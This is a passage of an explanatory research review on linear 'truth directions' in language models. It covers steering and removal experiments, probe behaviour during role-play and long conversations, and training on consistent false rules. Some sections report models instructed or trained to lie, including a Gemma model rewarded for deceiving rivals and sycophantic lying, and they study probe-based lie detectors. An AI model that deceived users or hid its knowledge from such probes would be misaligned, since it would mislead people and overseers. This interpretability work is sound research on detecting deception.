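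Researchers intervene on a direction in two ways. Steering adds a vector to hidden states while the model runs, and removal deletes whatever component the states have along the direction. In the invented example that introduced probes, the true statement about Paris has the hidden state (3, 1), the false one about Chicago has (1, 3), and the difference-in-means direction is (2, −2). Adding this direction to the Chicago state turns it into (3, 1), the same as the Paris state. Removal instead replaces each hidden state h with

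h − (h · v)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. The Paris and Chicago states both become (2, 2), so no probe can tell them apart. The states for Tokyo and Hanoi both become (4, 4), so other differences between statements survive. Steering shows whether later layers respond to a direction, and removal shows whether they depend on it.

### Changing the model's verdict

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues steered language models towards truthful answers in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Marks and Tegmark adopted the idea of shifting hidden states by the difference in means, but they fitted their probes on statements about cities or numbers and tested the resulting directions on statements about Spanish words.

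Each prompt contained two Spanish statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement in the training set to its score for the average true one.

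They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.56. The effect is the share of the gap that steering closes, (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8), or 0.85. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means steering makes the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

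| Fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
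| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction computed from city statements can almost completely reverse a model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. The two methods produce probes that classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means has a much larger effect on the answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model.

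Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller than" statements to the training set made the probe more accurate on Spanish but reduced its effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect may have shrunk because the step was smaller. In that model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements have roughly opposite truth directions, so pooling them partly cancels the shift from false to true. For example, the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0), which is less than a third as long as either. The pooled direction could be a better truth direction and still move the hidden states too little. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where the directions agree, pooling barely changes the effect.

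The results for likely text are harder to reconcile with a special role for truth. The likely-text direction comes from texts without factual claims and classifies truth badly, but in the smaller model it closes 70% of the gap for false statements, almost as much as the direction from "larger than" statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because truth and likelihood are correlated in the Spanish translations. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would help separate the effects of truth and likelihood.

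These experiments also measure only the labels "TRUE" and "FALSE", after a prompt with two examples and a request for a label. They show that models can use the direction when asked whether a statement is true. Pretraining text rarely contains such requests, and a model might use the direction only after one.

### Predictions after false sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B in a setting closer to ordinary prediction, where the text included no question about whether its sentences were true. They used CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct language after other sentences of the same kind.

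The negative log-probability of the correct answer was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, which makes the answer about 4.55 times less probable. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts a drop in probability, but the drop is far larger than the weak clustering in the Wikipedia documents would justify.

One reason may be that falsehoods cluster more strongly on the web. Another is that two sentences assigning people the wrong language look like the start of a list of wrong answers, and language models often continue patterns in their prompts. Some of the gap could also come from the true sentences used for comparison, which may make the model more confident.

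To test whether the truth direction is involved in prediction, Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of false sentences from that of true ones, multiplied the result by 3 and added it to every hidden state at layer 11, chosen because probes were most accurate there. Adding this vector tended to increase the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences, so it counteracted at least part of the false sentences' effect.

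This is the best evidence that the direction affects ordinary predictions, but it has weaknesses. Tripling the difference can push hidden states well outside their usual range. In the invented example, adding (6, −6) to the Chicago state gives (7, −3), which is further along the truth direction than any true statement. A vector that made the model more confident could raise the probability of the correct language wherever the model already ranked that language first. Because the sentences are affirmative, the vector may encode the polarity-sensitive feature (whether a person and a language go together) instead of truth.

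### When outputs and probes disagree

Models sometimes state falsehoods that their hidden states seem to mark as false. Kevin Liu and colleagues studied such cases in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). A model that tracks truth in order to predict text should sometimes predict falsehoods, so these cases don't rule out that the direction influences the output. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

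Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried removal on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they framed a falsehood in five ways. When they took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, such as the climate of Australia's capital, Sydney, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four.

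Davide and Collovà found 25 cases in which the model gave the false answer although the correct word was still readable in its middle layers. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them. They also trained a truth probe on 640 other prompts. The probe was 77% accurate, but removing its direction did not restore the correct answer in any of the 25 cases. They conclude that information can be linearly readable without controlling what a model writes.

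That conclusion is right in general, but this experiment is a poor test of it for truth. If the probe's direction carries the information that a claim is false, removing it should make the model less likely to correct the claim, so we should not expect the right answer to return. Adding the direction would be more informative, as would removing it when the model answers correctly and checking whether the model starts to make mistakes. The probe was also only moderately accurate, and Davide and Collovà fitted it with logistic regression, the method that gave the weaker effects in Marks and Tegmark's smaller model.

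*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports another negative result. Usama and Chang trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer reasoning problems correctly, and found that a probe trained on one model worked to some extent on others. Removing the corresponding part of the hidden states changed only 1.5% of predictions in one test and 5.5% in another, while disabling a single attention head changed up to 63% in one model. But the probes averaged 66% accuracy, and always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%. Removing a signal this weak is unlikely to change much, even if models use a stronger one. The probes also predict whether a model will solve a problem, not whether a statement it has read is true.

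For simple facts, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found single directions whose removal reversed almost all correct judgments. But they searched for directions with this effect, so their result does not show that removing a direction fitted to truth labels would do the same.

### What else a steering vector changes

A steering vector computed from true and false statements contains every average difference between the two groups, such as differences in likelihood, association or confidence. Any of these could cause the vector's effect.

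*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares general and domain-specific truth directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It uses 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. On average, adding the domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and suggest that general directions may play no causal role in truthful output.

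But adding the general direction made answers consistently worse, which should not have happened if the model simply ignored it. Ying and colleagues suggest instead that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophantic lying. Adding a direction fitted to sycophancy alone made answers even worse. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a direction that is general only across factual topics, like the one Bürger and colleagues found.

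Steering can also fail because the vector is a poor summary of the data. Braun examined this with 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each example, he computed the difference between the hidden states for an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not, then averaged these differences into a steering vector. The vector worked more reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups of hidden states overlapped less along it. In early layers, plain and negated city statements would not meet the first condition, because their differences point in nearly opposite directions.

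Braun also computed vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

The effect of a steering vector can reverse over a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, with no preceding conversation, steering a model along a factuality direction made it more inclined to answer "yes" to questions, as if everything in them were factual. After a long conversation about chakras, the same intervention made it more inclined to treat everything as non-factual. Results from prompts of a few sentences may therefore not apply to long documents, where a running estimate of the text's reliability would be most useful.

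*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling for the more general effects by measuring how much steering changes the log-probability of correct words and subtracting the change for random words. If steering raised correct words by 0.5 and random ones by 0.4, only 0.1 would be specific to correct answers. This control would detect a vector that disturbs all predictions, but it could miss a vector for likelihood or association, since correct words are usually likely ones.

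### Removing truth from ordinary text

A more decisive experiment would remove the truth direction while a model reads natural text and measure the prediction loss on the text that follows true and false claims. If tracking truth helps prediction, the loss should rise, mainly on claims that follow a false one. If the direction is an unused by-product, removing it should raise the loss no more than removing a comparable direction unrelated to truth.

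A brief search found no study that removes the truth direction and measures the effect on a model's predictions of ordinary text. The closest was *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which does this with a direction related to a model's own yes-or-no answers. How much the predictions worsened varied between models, and they worsened most where the direction lined up with those along which hidden states vary most on ordinary text. In Gemma-2-27B, hidden states varied about 63 times as much along the removed direction as along an average one. Much of the harm came from removing the direction at the first token of the text, but even with that token left alone, this model's perplexity (a measure of prediction loss) was 10% higher.

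A rise in loss after removing a truth direction would by itself be weak evidence that the model uses the direction to predict. Researchers would need to compare it with the rise from removing other directions along which the hidden states vary equally. They could also set the component along the truth direction to its average instead of zero, which would keep the hidden states closer to their usual values.

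Removing one direction might not stop a model from using information about truth, because it could still use others. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each classified truth well across all their domains. They also used least-squares concept erasure, which reduced the accuracy of probes for an erased kind of truth to chance. Applying it at every layer from the first one where truth is readable would stop later layers from recomputing the signal.

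The text would need labels for individual claims, which *LOCO* lacks, and many false claims. Based on the Wikipedia figures, knowing that an earlier claim is false improves prediction of the next one by about 0.013 bits, compared with only about 0.00001 bits when the earlier claim is true. An average over all text would hide an improvement that small, even if the model used truth exactly as the co-occurrence hypothesis predicts.

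## Does the direction follow the statement or the speaker?

A truth direction might carry information about a sentence's source as well as the sentence itself. The false sentence "The 1969 Moon landing happened in a film studio" could appear in an encyclopedia entry as an error, in a post on a conspiracy site, or in a novel as the speech of a character who believes it. A probe should give the sentence the same low score in all three places if the direction encodes whether the statement is true, but the score should change with the source if the direction encodes something about the speaker.

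That "something" could be the speaker's reliability or beliefs. Under the persona hypothesis, models represent reliability, which would lower the score of every sentence on the conspiracy site, including true ones. On the simplest reading of Andreas's account, models represent what the speaker believes, which would instead raise the score of the studio claim on that site.

| Sentence and source | True? | Reliable source? | Fits the source's beliefs? |
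|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on the Moon, encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes |
| Landing in a studio, encyclopedia | no | yes | no |
| Landing on the Moon, conspiracy post | yes | no | no |
| Landing in a studio, conspiracy post | no | no | yes |
| Landing in a studio, deluded character | no | no | yes |

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis allows a model to encode both a statement's truth and the document's reliability, because the model has to judge a sentence before it can carry an estimate of reliability forward. We would therefore expect truth to be readable at the end of the sentence and reliability at later tokens. Models assign correct answers lower probability after false sentences, so they do carry some information forward, but this result doesn't show what that information is.

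A change of context can also move the score because earlier sentences are evidence about later ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models and found that supporting and contradicting contexts affect where a sentence falls along the direction. Moving a premise along the direction also partly moved related hypotheses. But contexts that should have made no difference also had a sizeable effect.

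### Changes over a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, published by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind in January 2026, is the most detailed study of how the direction behaves as context accumulates. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with the factual answer "Yes" and half with "No". They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, then tested it on other general questions and on questions about the topic of a conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences).

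The measure is the margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other answer, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe gives the other answers a higher total score than the factual ones.

In a warm-up experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. This was enough to make the margin negative for general science questions. The probe may have detected the appropriate answer, which is normally also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, still labeled by factual correctness, to the probe's training data for the later experiments.

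They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
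|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer test, because people disagree about what the factual answers to questions about a model's consciousness are.

Several controls narrow down the cause. The change was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it does not depend on replaying someone else's words. It appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably read factuality. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious model with Gemma's name had only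 a somewhat larger one. When the model criticized its earlier answers after the chakras conversation, the margin moved substantially back towards the factual side but did not rise above zero.

Smaller Gemma models changed less. The 12-billion-parameter model changed in a similar but weaker way, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues could not use it for the remaining tests.

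The swings in the argument are hard to explain if the direction encodes only the truth of statements, since the facts stayed the same from turn to turn. Lampinen and colleagues attribute them to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. But the margin for general questions could stay stable even if the model took the speaker's reliability into account. Suppose a factual answer scores 3 and a non-factual one −3, and that distrust of the speaker lowers both by 2. The scores become 1 and −5, and the margin is still 6. When the researchers plotted the two kinds of answer separately, all answers in the consciousness conversation had shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, as they would if the model distrusted the speaker. The reversal on the conversation's own topic fits a direction that encodes what the character being played would accept as true.

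### True and false answers from the same persona

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) varied truth while keeping the speaker fixed. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from *1984*. Each character answered about 100 questions, and each model also answered them as an ordinary assistant. The researchers checked the answers by hand and ended up with 8,916.

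The researchers also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, as if the flat-earther had given each of them, because a probe could separate the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones by the prompt alone. When both answers follow the same prompt, a probe should score the false answer higher if it follows the character's beliefs and the true answer higher if it follows the facts. A general tendency to score the character's statements lower would affect both answers equally.

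They added tests for other features that could pass for truth. In one, the prompt describes a persona who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but who may or may not express it. In another, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. These are the AUCs of four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character | Attributed belief | Formatting |
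|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements in chat form, read at the end of the turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat form, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the top row, which uses Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, barely beats chance on what the characters say. Presenting the same statements as the assistant's words and reading the token that ends its turn makes a large difference. The "Did you lie?" probe does worse than chance when both answers come from the same character, perhaps because a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying from the character's point of view.

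Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the bottom row on the same kinds of statement, plus questions that the model has to answer incorrectly. This probe separates true answers from false ones almost perfectly, even when both come from a character who believes the false one. So the hidden states still contain a linear signal for the facts during role-play. The near-perfect scores on the added tests are less impressive, because the researchers chose the extra training data to remove those confusions.

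This seems to contradict the conversation study, whose probe still reversed even though its training examples also included deliberately wrong answers. The choice of model cannot explain the difference, since von Klinski and colleagues' probe also had an AUC of at least 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B. But they used a one-line prompt and a single question, while the chakras conversation built up a role over many turns. They also probed the hidden state at the end of a full sentence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed it at the word "Yes" or "No", where the model may mainly represent whether that answer suits the role. Running both probes on the same long conversations would show which difference matters.

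Sturgeon and colleagues used historical characters to vary belief while holding truth fixed. They compared false claims that a character would have accepted with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play the character raised the probe's scores for the accepted claims relative to the rejected ones, for all 15 characters. When unrelated encyclopedia facts replaced the biographical ones, the gap between the two kinds of claim was smaller in Llama and absent in Qwen 3 8B.

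The character's beliefs therefore shift statements' scores along the truth direction only slightly, since even fine-tuning barely raised the scores of the outdated claims. The statements were in the user's turn, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. This might have weakened the effect, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change the results.

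### Attributed beliefs and instructions to lie

A text can report a belief that its author doesn't share, and a model that predicts such text needs to distinguish the reported belief from the author's own. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories in which a character may be mistaken, each paired with a statement about the facts of the story. Linear probes on individual attention heads could detect whether the statement was true given the whole story and, separately, whether the character would believe it. Some heads precisely encoded whether the statement was true but almost nothing about whether the character would believe it. If a model can store a character's belief elsewhere, the truth direction does not have to encode it.

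False assertions in a prompt do not seem to override the model's own judgment either. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a method that needs no true-or-false labels, translating a middle-layer hidden state into the words it makes more likely and counting words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up much more often when the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B contained a false fact than when it did not. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. After that, new false facts produced no more of these words than true facts did. So a model can learn to accept what the prompt states, but ordinary training had not taught Qwen3-8B to do so.

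A conversation partner may have more influence. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's initial answers and left it unchanged. The probe's output then moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. The paper also describes work by Sarkar and colleagues in which one model's assertion shifted another's linear representation of whether a proposition was true. The Qwen evidence is correlational, and a persuaded model may have changed its judgment of the statement, which would not require it to represent the speaker.

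Instructed lies should be a clean test, because the model can judge the statement correctly but outputs the opposite answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on affirmative statements dropped from about 97% to 10%. Under all three instructions, linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the hidden state at the token just before it. Features extracted from the hidden states changed most between the honest and deceptive conditions in early-to-middle layers, around layers 10 to 15 for statements about cities.

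Long and colleagues' probes do not establish their conclusion that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. The team fitted a separate probe for each instruction, and a model that lies consistently answers "True" exactly when a statement is false. A probe that reads whether the statement is true and reverses the result therefore makes the same predictions as one that reads the answer the model is about to give.

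### When a probe fails but the information remains

Because of the same ambiguity, a probe's reversal during role-play does not rule out statement-level encoding. The probe might never have measured truth, and the model's own encoding of truth might not have changed.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructed a case where this happens. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials can't distinguish them. On rival trials they are always opposites, so a probe with an AUC of *A* for the true bit has an AUC of 1 − *A* for the prescribed answer.

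Training had rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for deceiving rivals. On rival trials, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still recoverable, although the first result alone might have suggested that the model had stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu points out that the second probe had about twice as many examples and may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. A secret bit is also much simpler than a fact the model has to recall.

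Refitting a probe for each context can make the direction appear to reverse. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe and one carried over unchanged from another prompt were both perfect on allies, but on rivals the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had an AUC of 0.986. Both probes were tested on the same hidden states, so the apparent reversal came from the fitting.

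In other settings, probes fail to transfer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied whether a question contains enough information to be answered. In three of four models, probes fitted on single questions had AUCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers when applied to conversations, while probes fitted on conversations reached about 0.93. The direction fitted on conversations was 57 to 81 degrees away from the space of the single-question directions. But the retrained probes could also benefit from patterns in how the researchers had built the conversations. Within a given turn, a classifier that used only features such as the number of turns and the length of the context did better than the probe.

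*How Context Shapes Truth* measured how much context rotates the truth direction in four models. The directions with and without a relevant context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never matched exactly. Contexts that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the direction more than contexts that agreed with it. However, each direction was the difference between the hidden states for two prompts, one with an instruction to support a statement and the other with an instruction to refute it, so the angle may reflect a change in how the model represents that instruction.

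The defence works well against the opposite-day result and the failure of simple probes on role-play, because probes with better training data recover the facts. It is weaker against the chakras result, where the probe already had such data. A better probe might succeed there too, but that would not explain why a direction that fits ordinary statements depends partly on the role.

### Varying speaker and truth independently

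An experiment that separates a statement's truth from its speaker's reliability would need to give the same true and false statements to reliable and unreliable speakers, and to read the probe both at the statement and later. For example, a text could begin with several claims about chemistry by one person, all correct or all wrong. The person would then make a true or false claim about a city, followed by a neutral sentence such as "The next chapter begins on page 12." The probe's training data should include both kinds of speaker making both kinds of claim, so that the probe cannot learn one property in place of the other.

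Suppose the average scores came out like this:

| Speaker's record | Claim about the city | Score at the claim's full stop | Score at the end of the neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct | false | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | true | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | false | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At the full stop, a true claim scores 0.8 higher than a false one from the same speaker, and a good record adds only 0.1. By the end of the neutral sentence, the truth of the last claim adds 0.2 and a good record adds 0.4. The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this pattern, because it holds that a judgment of each statement feeds a running estimate of the speaker's reliability. The record would have no effect at either point if the direction encoded only the truth of statements, and it would already have the larger effect at the full stop if the direction encoded only the speaker's reliability.

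None of the experiments above combines these conditions. Among those suggesting that the direction follows the statement, von Klinski and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its prompts establish both what each character believes and how unreliable the character is. A new experiment could separate belief from unreliability by giving all speakers equally poor records but only some of them a false belief about the city in question. It should also include base models, because nearly all the models in the experiments above had been post-trained.

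A version with two alternating speakers would test whether the model keeps one running estimate for the whole document or one for each speaker. If there is only one, the score on neutral sentences should change gradually as claims accumulate, whoever is talking. If each speaker has their own, the score should jump whenever the speaker changes, even before the new speaker makes a claim.

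## Does training favour truth, or any consistent pattern?

In the artificial texts that Ravfogel and colleagues generated, a subject's correct attribute is the one that follows it most often. They accept this and describe the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples. If 99% of their texts had paired France with Tokyo, the same model would have learned to treat "Paris" as the false attribute. A truth direction that formed this way in a large model would mark whether a statement agrees with most of the training text.

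Consensus is harder to rule out than likelihood as the pattern the direction tracks. Negated statements separate truth from likelihood, but a statement like "The city of Paris is not in Germany" is both true and generally accepted, so it doesn't separate truth from consensus.

For simple facts, the most common answer is usually true, partly because wrong answers tend to vary. Suppose that 40% of the texts naming a country's capital get it right, and the other 60% are split evenly among 12 wrong cities. Each wrong city appears in only 5% of the texts, so the right one is the most common answer. But if all the mistaken texts name the same city, that city becomes the most common answer. A direction that follows frequency would therefore match truth when errors vary, but not when many texts repeat the same misconception.

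Training might favour truth for a reason other than frequency. Correct answers often follow a rule, such as how to multiply, and one rule is easier to learn than thousands of unrelated mistakes. But a false rule can be just as easy to learn if people apply it consistently.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to every problem. The main training sets contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution written out step by step. This single-author preprint measures the probabilities that models give to answers, not the models' hidden states.

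In one version, the errors are random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, one false rule applies to every problem of a given type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. A model that only reproduces how often each solution occurs would assign half the probability to the correct solution in both versions.

Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution, which exaggerates the preference when errors vary. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, about the average here, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any single error, even though the model gives right and wrong solutions the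 same total probability.

Krestnikov therefore counts every error that his generator can produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The table compares this measure with two pairwise ones. The first is the correct solution's share when compared only with the error in the training set. The second is the percentage of these pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution, after adjusting for length.

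| Parameters | Random errors: share against all errors | Random errors: share against one error | Random errors: pairs won | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigns the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above neutral. On the pairwise measures, the excess is about 28 and 37 points, three to four times as large. With a second training set from a different generator, the share at this size was almost the same, at 59.4%.

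The low shares in the smaller models do not mean that these models favour errors, because small models give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, and the measure counts these as errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related, error-free set of problems, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The small models could therefore weakly favour correct solutions without the measure showing it.

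With consistent false rules, the results show no sign of a preference for the correct solution at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems whose solutions have equal length, the shares are between 46.7% and 49.3%. Each problem has only one possible false solution here, so pairwise scoring doesn't exaggerate the result as it does with random errors.

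When consistent errors outnumber correct solutions, the models favour the errors. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. Random errors have a weaker effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the training solutions.

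The pattern also appears in larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. On new problems of equal solution length, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with a consistent false rule. These models are small by current standards, and most of the material is mathematical.

### Why compression remains a conjecture

Krestnikov's experiments grew out of the link between prediction and compression. Lowering the prediction loss is equivalent to compressing the training text, because a token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. If 12 errors are equally likely, specifying which one occurred takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Specifying the errors in 5,000 problems takes about 18,000 bits, whereas a false rule has to be stored only once. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the correct rule and neglect the random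 errors.

This argument depends on the model having limited capacity. The loss is lowest when the model gives each of a problem's two training solutions a probability of one half, so a model that fitted its training set perfectly would be no more likely to produce the correct one.

If compression explained the preference, false answers that take more bits to describe should lose more probability. Two experiments tested this prediction, and neither supported it. In one, the training set used several false rules for each type of problem and chose between them at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the percentage of pairs won by the correct solution from 47% to 79%, which an earlier version of the paper presented as its central evidence. But the correct solution's share of the probability against all the false ones combined barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules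 it fell to 38.7%. The apparent preference came from splitting the false solutions' probability between more alternatives.

The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which adds a number from a fixed table to the correct product. A longer table gives the model more numbers to store. At 86 million parameters, lengthening the table from one number to 64 raised the correct solution's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared with the error in the training set. When it was compared with everything the table could produce, the share fell slightly, to 51.3%. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work and no longer claims to have measured it.

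This experiment also produced an exception to the main result. With only one number in the table, the false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every size. It may matter that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

Whether a model can predict an error seems to matter more than how long the error's description is. In another experiment, Krestnikov scored every model against the same set of about 17 errors per problem and changed only the rule for choosing which of them appeared in the training set. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was 54.9% in a 474-million-parameter model. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a rule the model could learn, the share fell to 43.4%.

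Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the error that the digit determined. The fall does not prove that the model had shifted towards the false system. The model may only have become less confident in its arithmetic, and the two training sets also contained different problems.

### From answers to directions

The most relevant experiment for factual statements uses 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Krestnikov mixed real paragraphs with an equal share of paragraphs in which every name had a fixed replacement, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters favoured the real version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The models therefore favoured a consistent false geography about as often as the real one.

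None of this shows how the models' hidden states encode the two kinds of answer. A model that gives both solutions equal probability could still have a direction that separates them, just as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models could compute both a truthful and an untruthful speaker's answer. But if two consistent systems are equally common, nothing in the training text marks one as true, and a probe trained on truth labels would only detect which system a solution belongs to.

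A model's outputs can also differ from what a probe finds in its hidden states. *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe of its hidden states favours "no". Sting sang in a band called the Police, so the output may reflect how often "Sting" and "police" occur together.

### What is true and what sounds true

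For some claims, the truth differs from what most people believe or find plausible. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used such claims to test checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus, two model families with public training data. Each prompt started with labelled claims whose truth matches how they sound, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. It then gave either a surprising truth, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or a common misconception, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

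Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models assigned to "True" and "False" on 287 surprising truths and 277 items about misconceptions. As pretraining went on, the models repeatedly switched between answers that fit the facts and answers that fit how the claims sound, and they did not steadily get better at telling the truths from the misconceptions.

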